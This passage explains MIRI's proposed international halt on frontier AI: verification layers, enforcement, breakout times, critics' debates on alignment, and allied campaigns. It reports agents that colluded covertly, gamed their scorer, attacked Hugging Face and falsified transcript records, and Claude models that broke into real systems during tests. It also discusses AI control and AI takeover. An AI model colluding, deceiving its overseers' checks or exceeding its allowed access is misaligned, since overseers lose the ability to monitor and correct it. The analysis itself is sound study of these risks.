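That is already over the limit, so with a limit this low the accounts would have to be extremely accurate.

Baker and colleagues combine methods like these into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Access | Readiness |
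|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | What each chip has run | Chips that both sides trust | Severe unsolved security problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that does not fit the owner's account | Devices inside the data centre | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the owner declared | Sensors, and a trusted cluster for reruns | Needs development |
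| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Safe ways to report | Available |
| Interviews | Lies and contradictions | Staff | Available |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | No consent needed | Available |

The three available layers all rely on people or spies, and Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers would give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. On-chip security has a poor record. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions of the relevant technology. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

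Both groups therefore see promise in separate monitoring devices that engineers could attach to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each chip would take one to three years, while new, more secure AI chips would take two to five. They also wanted an early start on a data centre that rival governments would both trust, since it might take years of joint work. Baker and colleagues say readiness depends on funding, pilot projects and paying experts to try to break the equipment. The work seems to have started slowly. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features inside chips since early 2024, and still thought these features would take another two to five years.

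A halt could begin before any of this was ready. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. That would be safe, but expensive for everyone who uses AI.

The two groups differ more over how small a violation inspectors must catch. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, so their system might miss a training run that MIRI wants to ban. They also doubt that any fixed limit on computing can last indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They think verification would mainly give governments time to prepare defences against new AI abilities before they spread. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so it also has to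 restrict the research that improves the methods.

### Why ideas are harder to monitor than chips

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) looked for ways to detect forbidden research. He collected ideas from arms control, other regulated fields and ordinary AI research practice, and kept the 28 he found most promising. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at known organisations such as former AI developers, and five at the use of supervised chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He informally ranked the methods within each group by their costs and benefits. He did not test them, so the catalogue is a guide to further research, not evidence that the methods work.

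Research needs much less equipment than training a leading model. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, half of what the draft would let anyone own without supervision. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters this small. A new method may also be simple enough for one person to explain to another in conversation, whereas a chip has to come from a factory.

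Two things make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. And probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the field. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, the total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

Even this might leave too much. Suppose that methods now improve threefold each year and that progress falls in proportion to effort. With 10% of the effort, they would improve by

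3^0.1 ≈ 1.12,

or about 12% a year, and would still become three times as efficient in a decade. With 1%, the same progress would take a century. The success of a long halt therefore depends heavily on a number that Scher himself calls speculative.

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective against secret projects. He cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Both measures are consistent with the draft agreement, but Scher and colleagues concede that a government might see the payments as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

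For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it found forbidden research, which would protect the company's other secrets. Similar software could monitor requests to existing models. He also sees particular value in reviewing the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but could not use it on the large supervised clusters without revealing it to inspectors.

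Other measures in the catalogue would be much more intrusive. Inspectors could monitor researchers' work computers, make them work in secure rooms without their phones, or search their homes and files with an international warrant. Scher also lists polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk and are among the easiest measures to introduce.

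AI systems that do research themselves would weaken many of these methods. A secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer who might report it or accidentally reveal something in an interview. These systems are also easy to copy, and small ones might run on ordinary computers. Scher thinks people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of humans, but inspectors can only monitor the systems they know about. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could be used both to run these systems and to test their ideas.

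### Surprise inspections and the chemical weapons treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled their rules for on-site inspections of suspected hidden sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. In their draft, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search anyone leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to twenty such inspections a year.

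The draft gives its two most important members, the United States and China, more protection from inspection than the chemical weapons treaty it copies. Under that treaty, the country that inspectors want to visit has no right to refuse, whereas the draft requires both the United States and China to approve each inspection. China could therefore veto an inspection of a suspected secret project on its territory, and the United States could do the same. A veto would itself look suspicious, though, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites.

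No country had ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty when Scher wrote about it in 2026, so the treaty does not prove that a stronger right would work either.

The AI agreement also differs from the chemical weapons treaty in that it would leave most large data centres in use. Members of the chemical weapons treaty declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Keeping the data centres would make the AI agreement easier for governments to accept, but also easier to abandon.

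### Enforcement and breakout time

The first means of enforcement is to deny AI chips, and the machines that make them, to countries that don't join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, even members would need the council's approval to buy these machines, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and leave with the ability to make chips for years.

If somebody still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, governments would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy the site by military force, the prospect that had caused an outcry over Yudkowsky's TIME article. Under the draft, a government that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory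 or overthrow the other government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules.

Most warnings would be less clear than a confirmed secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspected cluster, and partial penalties. They hope the harsher measures would deter violations without being used, since sanctions and attacks also hurt the countries that carry them out.

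These measures could work against a small country that depends on foreign chips, but they would be much weaker against the United States or China. The council could not declare that either had broken the agreement without that country's consent. The other could still act alone, because the draft lets any member take protective action on credible evidence. But the military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including the strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, were against countries without nuclear weapons. Sanctions might fail too, as they did with North Korea.

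Other governments would also have to respond quickly. *Breakout time* is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence after openly abandoning the agreement. A country that followed the rules for leaving would first give up its large clusters, but one that expelled the inspectors would still have them. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Nobody knows whether any of these would be enough for a superintelligence. The draft's ordinary dispute procedure gives an accused country five days to answer a complaint, so other governments might have to act before the procedure was finished.

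If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but Scher and colleagues rejected that option. They are optimistic that good verification and strong political will could stop a rogue state in time even with the chips still in use. They also mention that governments could lengthen the breakout time without destroying anything, by moving important data centres to third countries or fitting chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The draft allows for remote shutdown but does not require it.

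Such locks would be powerful because a country that expelled the inspectors would soon be unable to use its chips. But they would need secure hardware that may be years away, and a government could abuse them. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement. If that rule applied to a shutdown, a country that broke the agreement could protect its chips by refusing consent. If either the United States or China could alone withhold approval for chips to keep running, each would need the other's permission to keep using AI in its companies, hospitals and government offices.

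## Why do many researchers who fear AI reject MIRI's view of alignment?

Many researchers who think AI could kill everyone still reject MIRI's near-certainty that it would. They expect AI to improve in steps that leave time to find and fix mistakes, partly with the help of AI itself. Critics who reviewed the book from this position include the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism; Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research; and Clara Collier, writing in the magazine Asterisk. In 2026, AI agents misbehaved on a large scale and AI research sped up, which made these critics' hopes look more fragile but did not establish that alignment will fail.

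### How worried are the critics?

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the danger for ordinary readers, but advised them to skip the third, on the remedy. He would have supported the weaker thesis that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on course to do so. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but was harsher about the book in *More Was Possible*. According to Collier, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, though both were much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares about its main premise. Mowshowitz was closer to MIRI's view than Alexander was, and in his review wanted only to add "probably" before "dies".

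MacAskill gave his estimate in a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is the fullest answer anyone at MIRI has given these critics. Wennerberg (2026) collected two more estimates in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 1–10% | An AI takeover, with some variation depending on the definition |
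| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Perhaps 20% | Misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year, including through war or biological weapons |
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction, if governments do not act aggressively and soon |

These figures cover different events and periods, so they cannot be ranked. But Shlegeris's figure is alarming, and he still thinks the book fails to prove its thesis.

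### Would gradual progress give people time to learn?

Shlegeris had some sympathy for the claim that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone, but he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares often drop those qualifications. Superintelligence might be decades away. By then people might have used powerful AI for years, and researchers would have much more experience with systems that caused unintended damage. The unqualified conclusion assumes that none of this would matter, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in their book to support that assumption. He once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and made a similar argument himself, but he began to change his mind about five years before his review, when he reconsidered how fast AI would improve.

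Collier's related complaint is that the book barely mentions "fast takeoff", a rapid leap from below human ability to far above it. Collier thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on such a leap. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He told Collier that his argument does not need a fast takeoff.

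MacAskill wrote that a slower one would let researchers first align or control a system slightly weaker than AGI. They would use that system to help align AGI, then use both to align something a little stronger, and so on. Humans would never have to align a superintelligence unaided.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with a story much like the book's example of the mock dictator. In his story, a general's army grows by only one soldier a day but will eventually be large enough for a coup, and earlier tests may not reveal what the general will do then. Bensinger compared slow progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He added that the book's story of Sable is itself gradual, with AI stuck at about the human level for a while.

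Christiano did the most to popularise the view that AI would progress gradually, but in 2018 he still put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30%. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later did.

The story of the general leaves out what his superiors could learn by watching him. If they have seen him command 1,000 soldiers, then 2,000, and so on until the day before he could succeed, one more soldier changes little about him. Their observations would mislead them only if he had hidden his intentions all along, or if having power changed what he wanted. MIRI expects both to happen with AI. Bensinger pointed out that a system's abilities change as well as its opportunities, so methods that worked on weaker versions may stop working.

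Collier says MIRI believes that studying today's systems teaches nothing useful about a superintelligence. Bensinger calls this a common caricature and says MIRI considers such work relevant but insufficient. Bensinger's version is more plausible but harder to prove. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that all the work people might do, with AI assistance and perhaps some extra time, would fall short, and he still saw no good argument that it would.

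### Has training worked better than MIRI expected?

Collier thinks the way companies make AI may help with alignment, because models learn from text that people wrote and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. When models do harm, the reasons are usually familiar. Flattering chatbots, for instance, make money by keeping customers talking. The book's example of an alien mind is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier compared Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend and saw nothing very alien in its behavior. By September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare.

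Collier also notes that Yudkowsky predicted strange AI values as early as 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. He then expected the values to change suddenly as the AI improved itself. The book instead bases much of its case on companies growing their systems by training. Collier argues that if the conclusion stays the same when the technology turns out to be completely different, it cannot depend much on the details of present systems.

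Bensinger replied that companies fix symptoms without understanding the cause. They may carefully train a model to follow its rules and then find that it breaks them when a user switches to Portuguese. He also thought the standard was too low, because a chatbot can behave well enough to keep its customers and still be far from safe as a superintelligence. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton had called the usual method of training on human ratings "a pile of crap".

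Collier agreed that techniques that controlled a small model in 2023 might fail on much more capable ones, but objected that Yudkowsky and Soares used Sydney as evidence of danger without telling readers that Microsoft's problem had largely gone away. That criticism of the book is fair. But Sydney's disappearance is evidence about ordinary conversations, where companies see the failures and have a commercial reason to correct them. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for days without supervision.

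### Could people survive an imperfectly aligned AI?

MacAskill thinks current systems are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically so, and that a superintelligence could have the wrong goals and still be safe to live with. He imagined one that wanted only to make paperclips but disliked risk and kept its promises. It might accept a guaranteed share of the world's resources rather than fight a war it could lose.

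A simple calculation, which is not MacAskill's, shows when such a deal would work. Suppose the AI values a share *s* of all resources at √*s*, so that each extra bit matters less to it than the last. A takeover succeeds with probability *q* and gives it everything, and failure leaves it with nothing. It prefers the deal if

√*s* > *q*, or *s* > *q*².

If an AI takeover has a 50% chance of success, people can avert it by offering the AI a little over a quarter of the world's resources. At 90% they would have to offer more than 81%, and at 99% more than 98%.

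Bensinger mainly replies that taking control is risky for a weak AI but may be the safest course for a strong one, which corresponds to a rising *q*. Even a cautious AI would have to consider that humans left in charge might build a bolder rival. He also thinks that an AI has a tangle of drives that happened to produce good results in training. As the AI became more capable, it would discover options nobody had trained it for, and some of its drives would favour those options over human welfare.

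MacAskill was asked what would happen if people could not make deals with an AI, and he said the right response was to make sure that they could. Bensinger thought it would be more natural not to build the AI. A deal would also depend on the AI's honesty, which researchers would have to achieve through alignment. MacAskill still identifies a weakness in MIRI's case, because an AI could leave people alive without sharing human goals. His argument works best for systems that are not much stronger than humanity, and deals with them could give people time rather than lasting safety. Shlegeris sees substantial danger well before that point, because he thinks people might hand control, deliberately or not, to AIs much weaker than the ones in the book.

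### Could AI do most of the alignment research?

MacAskill is optimistic mainly because, once AI systems reached roughly human ability, companies could run enormous numbers of them to work on aligning the next generation. Researchers might also gain time with "control" measures, which are meant to prevent harm from an AI that nobody trusts.

Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a conversation with a MIRI colleague, expected that if companies kept racing, "basically none" of the necessary progress would come from today's researchers and AIs that were not yet superhuman. He thought current work was mostly trial and error, and that doing much better would require a new understanding of intelligence. An AI able to supply that understanding would probably also be able to notice that its preferences differed from its makers'. He complained that people kept expecting AI to transform alignment research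 the following year. He asked them to name a result that would convince them it wasn't working, and to say how much time governments would then have to respond.

Without an answer to that question, companies following MacAskill's plan could always justify one more step. MIRI faces the opposite question of how much success by AI researchers would make it more hopeful. The two sides also disagree about whether people could recognise good alignment research when an AI produced it. If they could, even an untrustworthy AI would be useful, as Christiano argued in 2022. Otherwise, more AI labour would mostly produce work that nobody could judge.

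### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents provided a test of some of these claims. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one came from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared a software store. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for a way to cheat, they found traces of other agents in the store. One of them turned part of the store into a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used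 it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct code for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. An agent called PHASEONE[big] assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

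The attack makes it harder to defend present training by pointing to how rarely chatbots turn hostile, as a defender could have done two months earlier. These agents concluded in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and they went ahead. The 1,200 were a small minority of all the agents, at most about 6% if OpenAI ran 20,000 or more. But over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Many others may therefore have behaved well because they lacked the opportunity to take part.

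Collier's point about motives is better supported. The agents were trying to pass a test and help their peers, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to harm people. They had learned to pursue a score too hard, which is a familiar problem in training. This offers some reassurance about their goals, but little about what they were willing to do to achieve them.

Gradualists can also take some encouragement from how much people learned from the attack, which killed no one. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand full transcripts. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, even while they discussed faking evidence. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

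However, the warning was nearly missed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small trials, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But people would read the same transcripts, so agents trying to deceive them could use the same technique.

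The investigation was also a small trial of AI-assisted alignment research. The investigators used AI agents to analyse 1.2 million entries from the software store and about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than three people could have read in six days. But MINT Research notes that the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The agents saved the investigators a great deal of time, but the investigators still had to check the results. They could check them against a real event, which is not possible for a theory about how a future superintelligence would behave.

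### Recklessness at Anthropic

Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

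MIRI's argument depends on systems that hide their flaws until they are powerful. The Claude models did not hide theirs, which makes these incidents look like the visible, correctable failures that gradualists expect. But the incidents also fit MIRI's claim that training for success produces systems that push past obstacles. They are weaker evidence of bad goals than the attack on Hugging Face, because the testers had given the models a reason to think that nothing they did was real.

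### How people read the incidents

Yudkowsky and colleagues used podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the summer's events as a series of secret AI "civilizations" inside OpenAI, with leaders, debates and acts of self-sacrifice, each wiped out and replaced by another. People who already hold MIRI's view see these events as what they expected before a catastrophe.

People with other views were also alarmed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the agents' ability to form a collective was among the things that worried him most. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) did not think better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the effective altruism forum, the writer had thought extinction unlikely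 partly because society would eventually crack down on the companies. The writer still believed this and hoped the attack would prompt a crackdown, but saw little sign of it yet.

Both sides had predicted trouble of roughly this kind, so the incidents do not settle the argument about a superintelligence. MIRI expected agents to cheat and escape, and Shlegeris expected researchers to see AIs do noticeable damage before superintelligence arrived. They disagree about how the response will go. If companies find the cause and the next few generations of agents stop colluding even when they have the chance, the gradualists will have a good example of learning from failure. It would support MIRI's view if the agents merely became better at hiding their collusion.

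### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The time available for learning may be shrinking. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the question, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

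The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the conclusion.

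In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Faster research can help or hurt alignment, depending on which research speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that at the old pace dangerous AI were six years away and solving alignment would take five.

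| Speed of work on capabilities | Speed of alignment research | Years until dangerous AI | Years until alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 6 | 5 |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 3 | 2.5 |
| Twice as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 3 | 4.2 |
| Old pace | Twice as fast | 6 | 2.5 |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, researchers still finish alignment first. But governments have three years to prepare instead of six, and AI does not halve the time needed to negotiate a treaty. If alignment research speeds up only a little, dangerous AI arrives first. This could happen because AI has improved most clearly on tasks whose results people can check, which excludes much of alignment. The last row is the most favourable, but it requires companies to use AI for alignment while holding back capabilities work. And if MIRI is right that alignment could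 take generations, none of these speeds is enough, since even at double speed a fifty-year problem would take twenty-five years.

MacAskill's optimism depends partly on a fairly moderate acceleration. His best guess was that once AI did all AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at the 2025 pace, though he gave a 10–20% chance to something much larger. METR's estimate is compatible with his, since people still do part of the research, but it shows acceleration starting earlier than some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put AI that could improve itself without human help less than a year away.

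In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) drew two conclusions from METR's work. He thinks superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028 if nothing slows development, so in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He also wants some people to concentrate on aligning the first AI systems that do research, in case nobody slows down. Gradual improvement gives people many chances to learn only if they have enough time between generations of AI to understand what went wrong.

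### Facts or acceptable risk?

The four objections are about facts: whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, whether good behaviour lasts, whether people could live with an AI whose goals were slightly wrong, and whether they could check alignment research done by AI. Experiments can help answer each question, but nobody can test the final step, to a system capable of killing everyone, without taking that risk.

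MIRI and these critics disagree less than it first seems about how much risk to accept. Bensinger initially read MacAskill's review as a call for governments not to intervene while companies raced. He argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Shlegeris, who wants companies to meet a very strict safety standard, told Bensinger that he had misread the review. Bensinger then thought that MacAskill probably agreed with MIRI about most of what mattered for policy, though MacAskill had not yet confirmed it. He considered such agreement far more important than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise near-certain death, so reviewers were entitled to answer that claim. MacAskill later wrote that he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power and saw a need to slow the most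 dangerous period of AI development.

MacAskill said he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. He did not defend a 10% risk as acceptable, and he prefers many smaller measures, technical and political, that each help a little. Whether those measures would reduce the risk enough depends on how hard alignment is.

Even at the bottom of his range, people with different values could disagree about whether to accept the risk, and experiments on AI couldn't settle which of them is right. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept that risk if AI seemed likely to cure enough diseases, while someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might not.

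## Which other organisations joined, adapted or declined the call for a halt?

Few organisations ask for as much as MIRI does. The Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop work on the most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then a treaty, and it names MIRI's draft agreement as one governments could try to negotiate. In 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees, and later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, also asked for ways to slow or limit progress, but both companies still intend to build more capable AI.

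| Who | Demand | Condition for ending it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | International halt, with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Researchers and governments know how to build superintelligence safely | November 2025 |
| PauseAI | Treaty to pause training of the most powerful general AI | People can build it safely and keep it under democratic control | Since 2023 |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence everywhere | None in its main demand | 2026 |
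| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | October 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Licences, liability, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities | None given | September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Pause in AI research, then an international slowdown | High confidence about how to build dangerous AI safely, or failure of talks with China | December 2026 |
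| AI company employees | Tools for slowing AI development later | Nothing would stop yet | July 2026 |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Outside evaluators, safety laws and waiting periods | Each waiting period would end after 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided so | September and November 2026 |
| OpenAI's leaders | Agreed limits on how far AI exceeds human ability | Developers show adequate safeguards at each limit | November 2026 |

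### The 2025 statement and MIRI's draft

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought too weak to sign. In October 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon and one of Apple's co-founders among the first signatories.

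MIRI's draft agreement followed in November. Scher and colleagues present it as showing what the statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". But its terms are much more demanding than the statement's, and almost nobody who signed the statement in October can have read the draft.

The statement covers only superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop development earlier, before anyone builds AI that could take over AI research from people. Someone who thinks companies can safely build an artificial researcher, but should go no further, could therefore sign the statement and reject the draft. But nobody can test a model for superintelligence before training it, so a government that adopted the statement as law would need some earlier limit to enforce it, though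 that limit could be much higher than MIRI's.

The two texts also differ on who can end the ban. Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments could agree to resume even if most of their citizens objected. Under the statement, they would also need public support, which a frightened public might withhold long after the scientists were satisfied. The statement does not define "strong" support or say which countries' publics must give it. Scher and colleagues would let world leaders add public consent as a condition, but do not require it.

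The statement does not mention inspections, sanctions or military force, which is probably one reason people as different as Bannon and Hinton could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that a ban appeals to many kinds of people, but weak evidence that those people would accept inspectors in data centres or a ban on publishing some AI research.

In September 2026 the institute called for measures that any country could introduce by itself. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, said every country should license AI companies, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. He also asked for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities", above all *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This demand is narrower than the 2025 ban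 but does not withdraw it. A country with no frontier developers could not halt much by itself, but it could exclude foreign companies from its market, which would matter if the market were large enough.

MIRI cannot claim to have persuaded the Future of Life Institute to want AI development stopped. The institute published its 2023 letter before Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME. It later moved closer to his position, but many other events in the meantime may have contributed to that change.

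### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI's demand is about as broad as MIRI's. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls on people to prevent "anyone, anywhere" from creating superintelligence. MIRI defines superintelligence by its cognitive abilities, but ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system that was smarter than every human but confined to a laboratory would meet MIRI's definition but perhaps not ControlAI's. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a law, because a system's power depends on what people let it control, and inspectors cannot determine that from the size of a training run.

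ControlAI concentrates on legislators and has briefed more than 400 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign, while MIRI has published no comparable count.

Some of these supporters may not want a ban. A Guardian report of December 2025, to which ControlAI links, described scores of British parliamentarians as joining a call to "regulate" the most powerful AI systems. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, endorses ControlAI's work and wants an international agreement that covers the risks of superintelligence, but her endorsement does not ask for a prohibition. Some endorsements of MIRI's book likewise did not amount to support for a ban. ControlAI itself has consistently called for one. Andrea Miotti, who runs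 ControlAI, urged governments in September not to wait for another "warning shot". The article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), appeared in TIME, as Yudkowsky's had three years earlier.

PauseAI is a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The condition of democratic control resembles the Future of Life Institute's demand for public support. The proposed pause is international and has no fixed length, so it is much closer to MIRI's halt than to a company's decision to stop for a few months.

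### A treaty first, with a fallback

The AI Futures Project has responded directly to MIRI's proposal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then to "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland gave the project's own proposal, "Plan A", and MIRI's draft agreement, "Plan S", as examples of a suitable deal.

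Lifland agrees with MIRI that safety would take a long time. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI to help them, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

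The two organisations differ over what to do if China refuses. Lifland would then have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. The project calls this Plan B. In 2025, MIRI's governance team considered an American race for superintelligence and rated the risk of losing control as high. Plan B is slower and more cautious than that race, but it makes sense only if careful development has a real chance of success without a halt. Someone with MIRI's view of alignment would expect Plan B to end in extinction too, though later. Plan B also gives Chinese leaders a reason to sign, because if they refuse, they have to compete with a country that starts ahead of them.

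Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had sorted plans in a similar way in October 2025, by how much political will there was. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement and slow AI down for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the US government takes the danger seriously and uses the country's lead to allow a shorter delay. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety. Plan D relies on a small group of worried employees inside a company that will not slow down much. Greenblatt's scheme gives researchers something to work on in each case, whereas MIRI puts nearly all its effort into the first because it expects the others to fail.

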